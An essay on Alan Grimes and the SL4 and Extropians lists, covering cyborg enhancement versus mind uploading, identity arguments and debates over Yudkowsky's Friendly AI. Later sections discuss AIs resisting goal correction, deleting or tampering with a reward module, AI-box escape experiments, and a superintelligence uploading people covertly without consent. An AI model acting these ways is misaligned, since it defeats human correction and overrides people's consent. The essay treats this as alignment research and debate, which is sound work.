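# Alan Grimes on Cyborg Enhancement, Mind Uploading and Friendly AI

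## Alan Grimes and the mailing lists where he argued

Alan Grimes posted in the early 2000s on SL4 and the Extropians list, two email discussion lists about the far future of technology. He reputedly advocated cyborg enhancement, which means adding devices to a living body and brain step by step while keeping the original person. He reputedly also opposed mind uploading, the copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, and dissented from Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's program for an artificial intelligence that is benevolent and stays so as it improves itself. Searches have turned up no posts by Grimes that confirm these views. Without a dated post, it would be unfair to credit him with a particular argument or with one side of a quarrel with a moderator. The lists and their members' shared vocabulary are much better documented.

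### The Extropians list

The Extropians were techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Their movement began with a print magazine, *Extropy*. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue, co-edited by Max More and T.O. Morrow, came out in August/September 1988 in 50 copies. It covered life extension, machine intelligence and space exploration, and it already included both intelligence augmentation and uploading.

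According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the email list followed in 1991. The essay also reproduces the movement's principles, and the one on self-transformation includes "seeking biological and neurological augmentation". So a subscriber who wanted brain implants was arguing from the movement's own principles. Such a subscriber and the fans of uploading all wanted to change the human body, and if they disagreed, it was over how much of it to keep.

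*A double feature on the Extropians* lists Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. It also lists Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whom it calls the three likely candidates for Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin.

The list was busy. During a 2002 argument about overposting, a subscriber counted around 2,100 messages in January, or nearly 70 a day, and 1,550 in February (*Re: META: List Overposting*). The subscriber asked whether the list was for general chatter among Extropians or had to guard its "list quality", and said another list was doing fine with 50 to 100 messages a day and no moderation.

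*Extropians By Subject* indexes an archive folder of 1,633 messages from August 2000. The threads include "First step toward uploading?" and "Borganization", along with discussions of gun control, the safety of soy, the Concorde and intellectual property, and several threads about Yudkowsky's name. A news item headed "Human ID implant to be unveiled soon" drew replies under "I love slavery!" and a string of others under "Transparency". At least some subscribers apparently thought about the politics of implants before the engineering.

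The successor list, extropy-chat, has lasted far longer than Grimes's time posting. In January 2024, Resch (2024), in *Upload/Download*, was still discussing uploading there with Keith Henson. They discussed how incredibly slow the physical world would seem to people whose minds ran a million times faster than before.

### SL4 and the shock levels

Yudkowsky founded SL4 for people who found the Extropians' usual subjects too tame. It was active by autumn 2000, and the two lists' memberships overlapped from early on. On 2 October 2000 Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, forwarded to the Extropians list a message that Goertzel, an AI developer, had posted on SL4 the night before. Atkins used it to defend the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. He told his opponent that the institute was the least of his worries, since it had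 no plans to use evolutionary programming (breeding programs by variation and selection).

The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky drew up to rank ideas about the future by how startling people find them. The levels run roughly as follows:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life, such as television |
| 1 | Virtual reality |
| 2 | Major genetic engineering |
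| 3 | Molecular nanotechnology |
| 4 | The Singularity |

The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* advises readers to find their own level by looking for the one they can face with "calm acceptance". They have probably picked correctly if the lower levels seem boring and the higher ones flaky. The institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread. It suggested rewording level 4 ideas to be friendlier to newcomers, but said it was not endorsing any level as the correct one.

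That caveat is easy to forget, because a high shock level sounds like an achievement, and a person who objects to a radical technology can seem merely shocked by it. A former Singularitarian, commenting on *Shock levels are point estimates*, pointed out that the original concept concerned only which ideas someone is comfortable with, not what they believe. The commenter was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. Uploading is at level 3 on Yudkowsky's scale, so nobody on SL4 could expect to shock the others by proposing it. But a subscriber could be comfortable with the idea and still think it a bad one, and citing that subscriber's shock level would not answer the objection.

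Many SL4 posts were long and technical, and some contained older work. In January 2002, Dan Clemmensen lamented that his 1996 essay on routes to the Singularity was lost. The novelist Damien Broderick had kept a copy, and Broderick (2002) posted it in *Paths to the Singularity*. In 2004, Bostrom used the list to announce an essay he had left half-written since 2001, on how "upward" evolutionary trajectories could end in dystopia. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, thanked him for covering, in much greater detail, a large part of what Wilson had been trying to say. Former members also remember Rolf Nelson's proposal for deterring a hostile AI and Justin Corwin's report on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

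### The shared vocabulary

By 1997 the Extropians list had a stock definition of uploading, which Tseng (1997) quotes in *Uploading, that's needed !! , Uplifting ?!*. It defines uploading as transferring a person's consciousness and mental structure from a biological medium to an electronic one. Calling this a transfer assumes that the person moves with the data, whereas a skeptic would say that the computer receives a copy and the person stays behind. The neutral definition, which allows for either copying or transferring, leaves the question open.

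Cyborg enhancement keeps the biological brain in place. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) mentions "cyborg" visions of biological brains and bodies wrapped in artificial additions, in a discussion of a world where nobody has yet programmed a human-level AI. In this scenario, then, cyborgs could exist before human-level AI does.

The Singularity is the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond prediction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term, and his *Technological Singularity* (1993) named several ways it might happen. A computer or a large network might become superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human brain directly, or people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Vinge's version therefore included cyborgs from the beginning, and a person can believe in the Singularity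 without favoring uploading or a self-improving AI.

A Singularitarian is someone who thinks the Singularity is desirable and actively works to bring it about safely. In June 2002, Goertzel suggested on SL4 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, by helping people understand the Singularity, was also trying to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He said that Kurzweil put all his effort into predicting the Singularity, and that every time they had spoken, Kurzweil had responded to the idea of influencing it with blank incomprehension.

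A seed AI is an AI built to understand and improve its own design. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is a weak case. Each generation knows more, which makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the learning stay the same. Human evolution is also a weak case, because natural selection did not become more powerful over time. In the strong case, the thing doing the improving is also the thing being improved. Goertzel had given the example of a brain that could insert new neurotransmitters or, at a later stage, replace its own neurons with entirely different structures.

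Because of this distinction, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a seed AI would grow exponentially, as culture and human evolution roughly had. A mind that rewrites itself might grow more slowly than an exponential early on and faster later.

The capital F in "Friendly AI" signals that the term refers to a property of an AI's design, not a pleasant manner. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* sets out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need. In April 2002, subscribers to the Extropians list discussed an AI that uploads people without asking them. Lee Corbin saw nothing wrong with this because he thought everyone would be better off uploaded. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Definitions of friendliness?*, answered that uploading people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, would be "friendly, but not Friendly". So the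 best-known advocate of Friendly AI did not think it permitted compulsory uploading.

### The end of SL4, and what survives

By 2011 SL4 was almost inactive. That March a long-time subscriber proposed formally closing the list, and the response was mixed and muted. The subscriber then compared its traffic with LessWrong's, a discussion site where many of the same people had gone, and found LessWrong about a thousand times more active. The subscriber left after a month in which the list received only spam.

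Former members gave different reasons for the decline. One had switched to commenting on the blog Overcoming Bias because they thought many potential readers would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list. The subscriber who proposed the closure thought this was a small problem compared with the repetition, the missing links and the lack of moderation. The complaint about moderation is some evidence that SL4 was not tightly policed, though it is one person's recollection and comes from the end of the list's life.

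Both archives survive in part. The public copy of the Extropians list runs to 2002 and has had gaps. That year, the subscriber who was counting messages found March and the whole second quarter missing. The early years are harder to get at because list policy at first kept even members from reading old messages. One member regretted this restriction in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)* in 1996. Three years later Yudkowsky, who thought the early posts were gone, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In *Re: Nextropians*, More told him to relax and said he had practically all of the list himself, back to its beginning in 1991 or 1992.

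SL4's messages are still readable in a copy from July 2013. Some dates in the Extropians archive are unreliable. Its August 2000 folder lists messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because a few subscribers had set their computers' clocks wrong.

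## Why Grimes preferred cyborg enhancement to mind uploading

Grimes's reasons for preferring cyborg enhancement are guesswork without his own posts, but other subscribers to the Extropians list shared the preference and explained it at length. In June 2002 Christofer Bullsmith started the thread "Uploading -- not quite what you want it to be?" and apologized in case the list had already discussed the subject. Bradbury (2002), in *Re: Uploading -- not quite what you want it to be?*, replied that the archives were "probably hip deep" in it.

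Bullsmith was no enemy of technology. He wanted to live forever and to improve himself beyond his current comprehension, and he took a personal interest in medical and computational enhancements. His interest in uploading was only academic, because he thought it would kill him. Two days later Bullsmith (2002) defended this view in a long reply to four other subscribers. Over the two messages, his argument runs roughly as follows:

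1. A person is a physical system, not the information that the system processes.
2. Scanning a brain and running the result on a computer starts a new system. It does not continue the old one.
3. So a scan that destroys the brain kills the person, and a harmless scan leaves the person's life expectancy where it was.
4. Devices that extend the brain, or replace it slowly enough, keep the original system going.
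5. Anyone who wants to live longer should therefore choose enhancement or slow replacement over scanning.

Whether this works depends a lot on the procedure. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes two ways people might leave their biology behind. They could scan the brain and load the result into a computer, or replace parts of the brain over time.

### Scanning a brain and running the copy

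Suppose a machine cuts a frozen brain into thin slices and records how the neurons connect and how strong each connection is. Bradbury thought a resolution of 5 to 10 nanometres should be enough. A computer then runs a model of the network, and the model wakes up with the dead person's memories. The operator could run the same recording twice. With a scanner that didn't destroy the brain, the original person could still be alive while the copy ran.

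J.K. Clark, one of the subscribers Bullsmith was answering, thought that you are not dead if something remembers being you. Bullsmith replied with a story in which he tells you about his life and, years later, you misremember one of his adventures as your own. You sincerely remember being him, but he is still dead. This does not refute Clark outright, because one borrowed memory is much less than a whole mind's worth. It does show that a memory needs the right kind of history to count, and Clark would have to explain why a scan provides one.

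Bradbury wrote that an exact information duplicate of you *is* you, but that it stops being you as soon as its information diverges. Copies would therefore have to stay in stasis or keep synchronized with each other. Bullsmith asked what the copies would diverge from if there were several of them and the scan had destroyed the original. Bradbury's view has a worse problem, because he also wrote that every letter he typed created a new "me", and that this did not matter as long as there was continuity of identity. If so, a person can survive a change in information, and identity depends on continuity, which Bullsmith thought a scan lacked.

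Goertzel took Bradbury's side in *Liberating Minds from Brains* (2002). He compared the mind to a computer file, which is distinct from the hard drive that stores it. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people will copy a file and delete the original without caring which copy they have, but most do care whether they are the one deleted.

The list had argued about multiple copies a year earlier. Lee Corbin wanted a wider definition of "I", under which several bodies running the same mind would be one person. Newstrom (2001), in *RE: uploads, identity, etc*, granted that the copies would be identical but denied that they would be a single entity. If you whisper to one copy, he argued, the other cannot answer, and if one secretly picks a number, the other cannot know which. He added that if the parts of "one" entity need not be aware of each other, we might as well call everybody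 in the universe one cosmic mind.

This shows that running copies have separate experiences. Corbin could accept that, and he admitted his definition was counterintuitive. But the argument doesn't settle what happens when only one copy is ever awake. Giulio Prisco put that case to Bullsmith. Suppose that last night aliens copied your brain into an identical body, destroyed the original and put the new one in your bed. Would it make any difference to you?

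Bullsmith said that he would have died on the spaceship. He imagined that the aliens' incinerator breaks down and the original walks home the next morning to find a double in his bed. In that case, it seems obvious that the original is Bullsmith. The incinerator never touches the man in the bed, so it would be odd if he were Bullsmith only when it works. Bullsmith conceded that he might be such a double himself and that, from his own selfish point of view, he would not care, though his parents would still be right to mourn their son.

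Philosophers have several theories that would settle the case, and they disagree about which is right:

- On a psychological theory, you survive wherever your memories and character carry on, so the man in the bed is you.
- On a biological theory, you are a living organism, and you died on the spaceship.
- On a closest-continuer theory, you survive as whoever best continues you, provided there is no equally good or better rival. The man in the bed is then you if the incinerator works.

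Bullsmith had considered the last idea. He suspected that when a scan destroys the body, people regard the copy as the "best candidate survivor" because nobody else is left. He did not trust this intuition, since a better scanner would leave the original alive and the copy would lose its claim. This is a real drawback of the theory, though not a contradiction, and some philosophers accept it.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

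Gradual replacement swaps small parts of a working brain for artificial equivalents, one at a time. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known version in his book *Mind Children*. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon studies a small clump of neurons and writes a program to simulate it. The patient uses a button to switch between the neurons and the program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then makes the program's connection permanent, removes the neurons and starts on the next clump. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, with no break in the patient's train of thought. The surgeon then disconnects the old body and puts the computer into a new one.

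Many people who would refuse a scan would accept gradual replacement of their neurons. Dee (1996), in *RE: Wet Uploading Organism*, said that an immortal copy did not seem to help *him*. If his neurons were replaced progressively, he wrote, he would feel as if nothing had changed and would "become digital" himself. In December 2000 Newstrom, in *Re: Immortality*, likewise preferred a method of uploading in which only one person exists at a time. He accepted that this left him without useful backups. A backup is a replacement, he wrote, and does nothing for an original who does not want to be deleted and replaced.

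Ramonsky made the most direct argument for gradual replacement. In a message to Bullsmith, Ramonsky (2002) called a running copy a different person, more like offspring. But Ramonsky saw nothing wrong with a prosthetic that does the same job as the piece of brain it replaces, or with replacing the whole brain a bit at a time. Ramonsky's reasoning was that the body has already replaced every cell you were born with, and nobody thinks this makes you someone else.

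The biology is wrong where it matters most, in the thinking part of the brain, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and are not naturally replaced. The argument can be repaired by basing it on the molecules inside neurons, which do turn over. But then it shows only that people survive when parts of their neurons are replaced by more of the same. It leaves open whether they would survive a switch to silicon, which is the question in dispute.

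Mark Gubrud, writing in The New Atlantis, criticized the argument that relies on a person feeling no difference when neurons are replaced. Thousands of your neurons die every day without your noticing, so perhaps you would not notice if a surgeon replaced a few. But if a bomb killed all your neurons faster than they could signal to each other, you would not notice that either, because you would be gone before you could feel anything.

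This is a good reply to Dee. Unlike the bomb victim, Moravec's patient goes on talking and reports that all is well. But the surgeon designed each program to produce the same outputs as the neurons it replaced. The patient's mouth would therefore produce the same words whether or not anybody was still there, and pressing the button proves nothing either way. This removes one popular reason for thinking that people survive gradual replacement, but it doesn't show that the process kills them.

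Bullsmith himself accepted gradual replacement. He compared a person to the Ship of Theseus, the ship in the old puzzle that has every plank replaced. He thought people clearly survive a change of materials, because their bodies change materials all the time, but that they cannot survive every type or pace of change. He said scanning was like buying a new computer and copying some files onto it, and suggested making uploading so "long-winded" that it became more like an upgrade.

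So his argument is against scanning in particular. Gradual replacement is also a form of uploading, so anyone who opposes *all* uploading needs a further premise, such as that the living brain is essential to the person. That premise has its own difficulties, because a cyborg can drift into uploading without ever replacing a neuron. Bradbury described how tiny robots at the synapses would connect the brain to outside computers through a network of optical fibres. (He doubted that a wireless link would work, and he expected trouble keeping the power low enough for the brain to shed the heat.) Over the years, more and more of the mind would grow outside the skull, until the death of the brain would be a minor loss.

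Bradbury called this "outloading", and thought nobody would die in the process because the brain never completely stops thinking. Every step is an enhancement in the ordinary sense, yet the process ends with a mind on a computer. A cyborg who wants to stay a cyborg has to choose a step to stop at and justify that choice. The simplest answer is probably to treat the devices as tools and never let them do anything the brain could not do without. This preserves the original person but leaves them mortal.

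### The body, and what implants cannot give

Bullsmith also complained that a brain scan leaves out too much. He could not remember his own phone number without his right hand and a keypad, so he argued that his memory was not all in his head. Ramonsky replied that this was procedural memory, the kind used for riding a bike, and that it still depends on electrical signals which a machine could reproduce. A person can imagine pressing piano keys and recall how the scale sounds. In *Re: Upload motivations*, a thread from January 1997, a subscriber who was "quite fond" of having a body had already objected to the idea that uploads would not have one, and saw uploading as swapping an old physical body for a new one.

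These replies imply that uploading would require simulating a body, which would be difficult. A psychologist at Georgia Tech, quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* (2025), likewise says that an uploaded brain would need all the inputs it always had, so someone would have to simulate sight, hearing, smell and touch, along with the ability to move and even to blink. Someone with implants would still have a body that provides most of this.

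On the other hand, uploading does seem to offer something an implant could not. A brain is in one place, and whatever destroys that place destroys the person. Bradbury proposed spreading a mind over distances so large that no local disaster, not even a gamma-ray burst, could reach all of it. He thought this would probably extend the person's life by trillions of years.

Implants also have an interface problem. Rogers (1996), in *Re: Uploading*, noted that signals need decoding both on entering the hardware and on returning to the brain, which would take immense computing power. Artificial neural networks might fit the brain better, but he considered them inefficient for many kinds of problems. He expected the cost of installing and integrating the hardware to exceed the benefit very quickly. His view of neural networks now looks outdated, but his concern about installation is still relevant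 because implants require surgery.

A person might also oppose uploading out of fear that someone will make it compulsory. The fear had some basis, since Corbin (2002), in *Definitions of friendliness?*, welcomed compulsory uploading. Bradbury and Yudkowsky both objected. Bradbury said it would violate the Extropian principle of self-direction, since some people might prefer to develop individually, outside any AI's control. Samantha Atkins, in *Re: Definitions of friendliness?*, asked what else one could do with a madman who would destroy himself and others and was too mad to agree to treatment. This dispute is about consent, so it gives no reason to refuse voluntary uploading.

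### Agar's wager

People who cannot decide whether an upload would be them still have to decide whether to do it. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, skips the metaphysics and asks whether uploading is a sensible risk. He argues that it is not, because nobody can ever eliminate the chance that it will fail. For a procedure that destroys the brain, the choice looks roughly like this:

| Choice | If the upload is you | If the upload is only a copy |
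|---|---|---|
| Upload | You live on, with a computer's speed and durability | You die, and a copy replaces you |
| Keep your brain and enhance it | You live on, with smaller gains | You live on, with smaller gains |

More testing would not help much. In 1999 a subscriber called den Otter proposed trying uploading on animals first, reasoning that a procedure that works for an ape will most likely work for a human. Animal tests would catch a faulty scanner, but an uploaded ape would behave like the ape whether or not the original had survived, so what the right-hand column describes would remain as likely as before.

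Uploading wins in one column of the table and loses in the other, so the table alone does not show which choice is better. If *p* is the chance that the upload is you, *U* is the value of life as an upload, *E* is the value of an enhanced life, and death counts as zero, then uploading is the better bet whenever *p* × *U* is greater than *E*. If *p* is 90%, an uploaded life needs to be only about 11% more valuable than an enhanced one. If *p* is 1%, it needs to be 100 times as valuable, and Bradbury was offering trillions of years of life.

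To resist this, a defender of Agar's conclusion has to argue that an enhanced life would be nearly as good, or that nobody should value a trillion years a billion times as much as a thousand. Both claims are reasonable. The defender can also point out that an enhanced person can still upload later, while an upload who turns out to be a copy cannot bring the original back. For someone about to die, though, *E* is close to zero and the wager favors uploading.

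If Bullsmith is right, the case for enhancement does not need the wager, because he would put *p* at zero for a scan. The wager is more useful to someone who finds his argument plausible but not certain, which seems sensible, since philosophers are still divided on the question.

### Whether AI would get there first

Enhanced humans might keep their identity but still be overtaken by AI. A thread called "IA vs. AI" discussed this problem in the summer of 1999, with IA standing for intelligence amplification, or making humans smarter. Den Otter wanted people to upload and upgrade themselves before anyone built a superintelligent AI, because the AI might well kill everyone. To illustrate the risk, den Otter asked whether you would get into a machine that kills you 90% of the time and gives you total bliss the other 10%.

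Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was offering something like a 1% chance of success instead, because uploading would come much later than AI. If technology kept advancing at its current rate, he expected AI around 2020, the destructive uploading of one person in 2040 with an effort like the Manhattan Project, and uploading kiosks at the supermarket in 2060. He was also worried about a nanotechnology disaster, apparently from about 2015, so he thought the timing would be tight even for AI. He claimed only that AI would be easier than uploading, not that it would be easy.

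Yudkowsky, though, distinguished uploading from intelligence amplification (IA) and said he was "real big on IA". A breakthrough in "neurohacking" would not worry him. If anything, it would improve his odds, because the enhanced people would be his friends. He expected smarter humans to help build AI. This is a problem for anyone who sees enhancement as an alternative to AI, since enhanced engineers may start by building smarter machines.

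Another argument concerns hardware. Leitl (2002), in *Re: Uploading*, noted that it is a long way from a frozen head to an upload fast enough to feel a wave of light arriving, and that an AI bred on the hardware from the start does not have that handicap. A brain with implants is presumably at an even greater disadvantage, because part of its thinking always runs at the speed of neurons. Chalmers concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

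This argument is close to decisive against implants if the aim is to keep up with AI. It is much weaker against Bullsmith, who wanted to go on living and to improve, because the existence of faster minds would not make him any less himself. Those minds might not leave him alone, however, and in 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance of a benevolent superintelligence at no better than 50%. The argument also doesn't favor uploading over enhancement, since Yudkowsky was using it against uploading.

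His dates were wrong, but the order he predicted has been right so far. AI has advanced enormously, while the Georgia Tech psychologist, who fully expects uploading to happen one day, wrote in 2025 that "we're nowhere close". Brain implants are more advanced than uploading, and some paralyzed people can now use them to move a cursor or produce speech. But these devices restore lost abilities and are still far from making anyone smart enough to compete with an AI.

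## Grimes's objections to Friendly AI and his own ideas about AI design

Grimes expressed his dissent from Friendly AI on a mailing list for programmers. In August 2002, he asked the developers of Squeak, a version of the programming language Smalltalk, for help with an AI he was about to write. When someone asked what it would learn to do, Grimes (2002) answered in *AI project. =)* that it would be a personal genie that could, for example, help him move off-planet. If necessary, he would also use it to fight other AIs, such as Yudkowsky's "psychotic" Friendly AI, which he thought was out to take over the universe.

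Grimes explained that if AI turned out even a tenth as powerful as the projections he had been reading, he wanted to make sure there was more than one. He argued that no AI, however benevolent, should have free rein over the world, because only a balance of power can guarantee our freedom. He credited this idea to America's founding fathers.

### The design Grimes objected to

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. In February 2002 a subscriber to the Extropians list suggested that self-improvement and Friendliness were separate applications running on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI needs all three. He guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into Friendliness.

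That last 10% had to deal with two dangers. An AI that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals, so they might drift. Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might keep its goals when they needed correcting. Suppose programmers tell an AI to make people happy, then realize that they meant something better and try to change its goal. The AI predicts that it would produce less happiness after the change, so by its current goal the change is a mistake, and it resists. Without some additional complexity, Yudkowsky feared, goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when we would regard them as stupid or wrong.

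His solution was an AI that treats its current goals as an approximation of its real aim. It can then take a correction as new information about that aim, and keep the aim through each revision while treating its current description of it as faulty.

Yudkowsky did not want the AI's goals to approximate the programmers' own opinions. In June 2002 he told SL4 that the question behind *Creating Friendly AI* was "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?", though people often mistook it for the question of how to stop AIs from turning on us. He said that a small team building a seed AI was standing in for all of humanity, and that it would be stealing the Singularity if it gave its own morals a privileged place in the AI. He proposed a "Law of Programmer Symmetry", under which programmers should follow only a strategy they would be comfortable seeing a different team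 follow.

The programmers would therefore pass on an understanding of how people argue about morality, and the AI would work out the values. It would go roughly like this:

1. The AI borrows the programmers' moral judgments and asks them about any gaps.
2. It builds a model of why they make those judgments.
3. It separates the causes peculiar to each programmer from the ones that all humans share, such as empathy.
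4. It tries out changes to the shared causes, for example by turning altruism up to the maximum, and checks whether the programmers recognize the result as a better morality.
5. If they do, it begins to rely on altruism itself and less on what the programmers happened to say.
6. When its judgment seems clearly better than theirs, they launch it.

The fourth step looks like the weak one because the programmers decide whether the new morality is better, so it may matter who they are after all. Yudkowsky was counting on human nature to lead different teams to the same morality. When a subscriber asked for evidence, he cited the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, who explain why complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. But people with the same emotions can still disagree about morality. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be many equally good moralities with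 no central one, in which case he thought the AI should pick a typical example.

The design also had to cope with its own flaws. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary conversation between a programmer and a young AI called Aileen. The programmer tells Aileen that if its makers are ever horrified by what it has become, it should assume they are right, even if that seems impossible. Wrongly going along with them is probably a recoverable error, but wrongly defying them is not.

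Aileen objects that in such a case it would conclude from its own reasoning that it was right, so the rule would have no force. The programmer answers that if Aileen really can see a mistake, it will probably still be able to see it after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this and infers that if the programmers start contradicting what they once said about recognizing mistakes, just to get their way, they are more likely to be wrong.

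The conversation is ingenious, but Yudkowsky wrote both sides of it. He warned that anyone who actually had such a conversation would be in a lot of trouble, because an AI that capable should have learned all this much earlier. Even so, he was tentatively ready to call the design "structurally inescapable" and said he had fixed every flaw he knew of, though he had no AI to test it on.

### A benevolent ruler or a balance of power

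Grimes called Friendly AI psychotic. He argued that it would be undesirable even if it worked, but gave no reason to think the design would fail.

The charge that a Friendly AI would take over the universe is partly unfair. In April 2002 Yudkowsky had said that an AI would not be Friendly if it took 99% of the universe for itself and left 1% for humans, even if it helped them on request. But he also thought that a seed AI might be eternal, or might make a choice with eternal effects. Such an AI could have final authority over everything without owning much of the universe.

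The Law of Programmer Symmetry deals with a different worry, that the AI would serve the people who built it. Subscribers to the Extropians list had raised this worry. When someone said that AI would be friendly to "your interests", one subscriber, Leitl, asked, "My interests, your interests, or Alan Grimes' interests?" If Yudkowsky's plan worked, the AI would be friendly to all of them. Grimes's objection would still stand, because even a good AI would rule over people, and they would be free only as long as it stayed good.

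To fight a Friendly AI, Grimes's genie would have to be about as powerful and stay loyal to him as it grew. Yudkowsky was trying to solve nearly the same problem, but for humanity instead of one man. So Grimes could not skip the 10% of the work that goes into Friendliness.

It is also unclear whether more AIs would be safer. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of turning out hostile, independently of the others. With one AI, the chance of disaster is 10%. With five, the chance that at least one is hostile is 41%, but the chance that all of them are is 1 in 100,000. Five are much safer than one if the good AIs can restrain the bad ones, but much more dangerous if a single hostile AI can do irreparable damage before the others stop it. If every team makes the same mistake, the chances are not independent and the extra AIs help very little.

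The balance could also fail because an AI might improve too quickly. The founding fathers divided power among human beings, who could not become a thousand times smarter than their rivals in a few days. A seed AI with a short head start might do something like that and end the balance. Leitl thought nobody needed to worry about this, because a "singleton", a single power in charge of everything, was "unphysical". If Leitl was right, there would be many AIs, as Grimes wanted, even if Grimes built none himself.

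### An AI that uploads people without their consent

The exchange about compulsory uploading began when spike66 (2002), in *singularity logic loop*, described an extreme scenario in which an AI writes all its own software in the last few minutes before the Singularity. It then uploads everyone into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. Yudkowsky agreed that any superintelligence worthy of the name *could* do that. Corbin liked the idea, but Yudkowsky called it "friendly, but not Friendly".

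In his June message on SL4, Yudkowsky said that if someone says "I want to die", their opinion overrides the value he sees in life. He regarded freedom as the central good, and thought that life, truth and joy mattered because people are free to value them. By the same reasoning, if a woman refuses to be uploaded because she thinks the upload would only be a copy of her, her refusal overrides the AI's opinion of her welfare. Even if the AI is certain that she is wrong and would be far happier in the simulation, it can argue with her but can't upload her against her will.

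Yudkowsky's answer on compulsory uploading should satisfy anyone who opposes uploading, but it was his best guess at what the AI would conclude, and the AI was free to conclude something else. He was already leaning slightly away from a Friendly AI that values *only* freedom and toward one that also has its own conception of the good. And when Leitl complained that nobody agreed on what counts as Friendly, Yudkowsky replied that he needed to get only the *structure* right and that the AI had to get the content right.

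Yudkowsky could say that a properly built AI would side with Corbin only if wiser versions of ourselves would do the same. He may be right, but the woman has no way to check this and nobody to appeal to. His answer also doesn't address Grimes's question, which was what would stop a Friendly AI from doing something other than what it ought to do.

This case is probably the best one for Grimes. If no human can notice the uploading, only another AI of similar power may be able to, and that AI might also be able to prevent it. But the second AI would have to care whether she consents. If both AIs agreed with Corbin, they would upload her anyway.

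### How Goertzel and Hibbard disagreed

Goertzel doubted that anyone could know in advance whether a Friendly AI would stay Friendly. In May 2002 he compared self-modifying goal systems to the weather, saying that people had made plausible arguments about the weather too, until they learned about chaos. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky objected that the weather does not make choices. He argued that a Friendly AI would understand philosophy and try to improve itself, and that anyone who saw only random drift would miss the forces keeping it on course.

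That fairly describes a Friendly AI that works, but Goertzel wanted to know how the builders could tell that they had one. He later questioned whether they needed a proof at all. He wrote that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", which is roughly that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and lead to disaster.

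Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines, proposed a rival design in which machines would learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the punishment. In December 2002 Yudkowsky argued that such a system would freeze its own goals as soon as it could modify itself, because the reinforcement module exists to change the AI's goals, and an AI that wants to achieve its current goals has a reason to delete it. He also asked how the design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted.

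Hibbard replied that a robust learner would have a model of the world, which it needs to work out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Yudkowsky had already assumed such a model and could not see what difference it made. He seems right, since a better model would only help the AI see that the module would change its goals. An AI that wanted the reward itself would keep the module but would then have a reason to tamper with it. Developers now train neural networks on enormous amounts of data and then adjust their behavior with feedback, which is closer to Hibbard's proposal than to Yudkowsky's specially designed goal system.

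Hibbard's view of power was almost the opposite of Grimes's. He believed that power corrupts people because human values are mostly selfish, and he hoped to give machines better values. He also wanted governments to regulate AI. Grimes did not think better values were enough, and he wanted another powerful AI to keep any powerful AI in check. His distrust of any single AI, even a good one, sets his dissent apart from the other two.

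Yudkowsky later harshly criticized his own early plans. On his website, he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers *Creating Friendly AI* and the claim that its design was inescapable. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that in 2001 he did not say "Stop" even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI. He thinks this was mostly because he flinched away from not being able to say he was ready to start coding.

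But none of this brought him closer to Grimes's position. The same website says that the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that comes from Earth, which is the situation Grimes wanted to prevent.

### The testbench

Grimes had sketched his own AI in the first post of the Squeak thread, earlier the same day. He called the software an "AI testbench". The AI would simulate the thinking of an imaginary user sitting in front of a screen of fixed size, say 800 by 600 pixels. After every screen update, it would receive an exact copy of the picture and look for changes. It would have an imaginary keyboard and its own pointer, which could do everything a mouse can. The pointer could not leave a "common region" of the window. Outside that region, the human user would have buttons, a line for typing and a column of logs.

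The AI would start with simple learning toys and move up to harder tasks. Grimes said he would do all the algorithmic work himself, but he did not explain how the AI would learn or what goals it would have. Fisher (2002), in *AI project. =)*, said the project sounded fascinating and liked the idea of Smalltalk, a language written in itself, "teaching itself to itself". No code or results have surfaced. The interface was a good idea, and some AI agents now operate computers in much the same way, by looking at the screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard.

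Grimes found the predictions he had read about AI shocking, and he wanted to control how fast his own AI gained power so that it would not become a risk to anyone. He planned to treat it as a "highly untrusted user" and lift restrictions as it grew.

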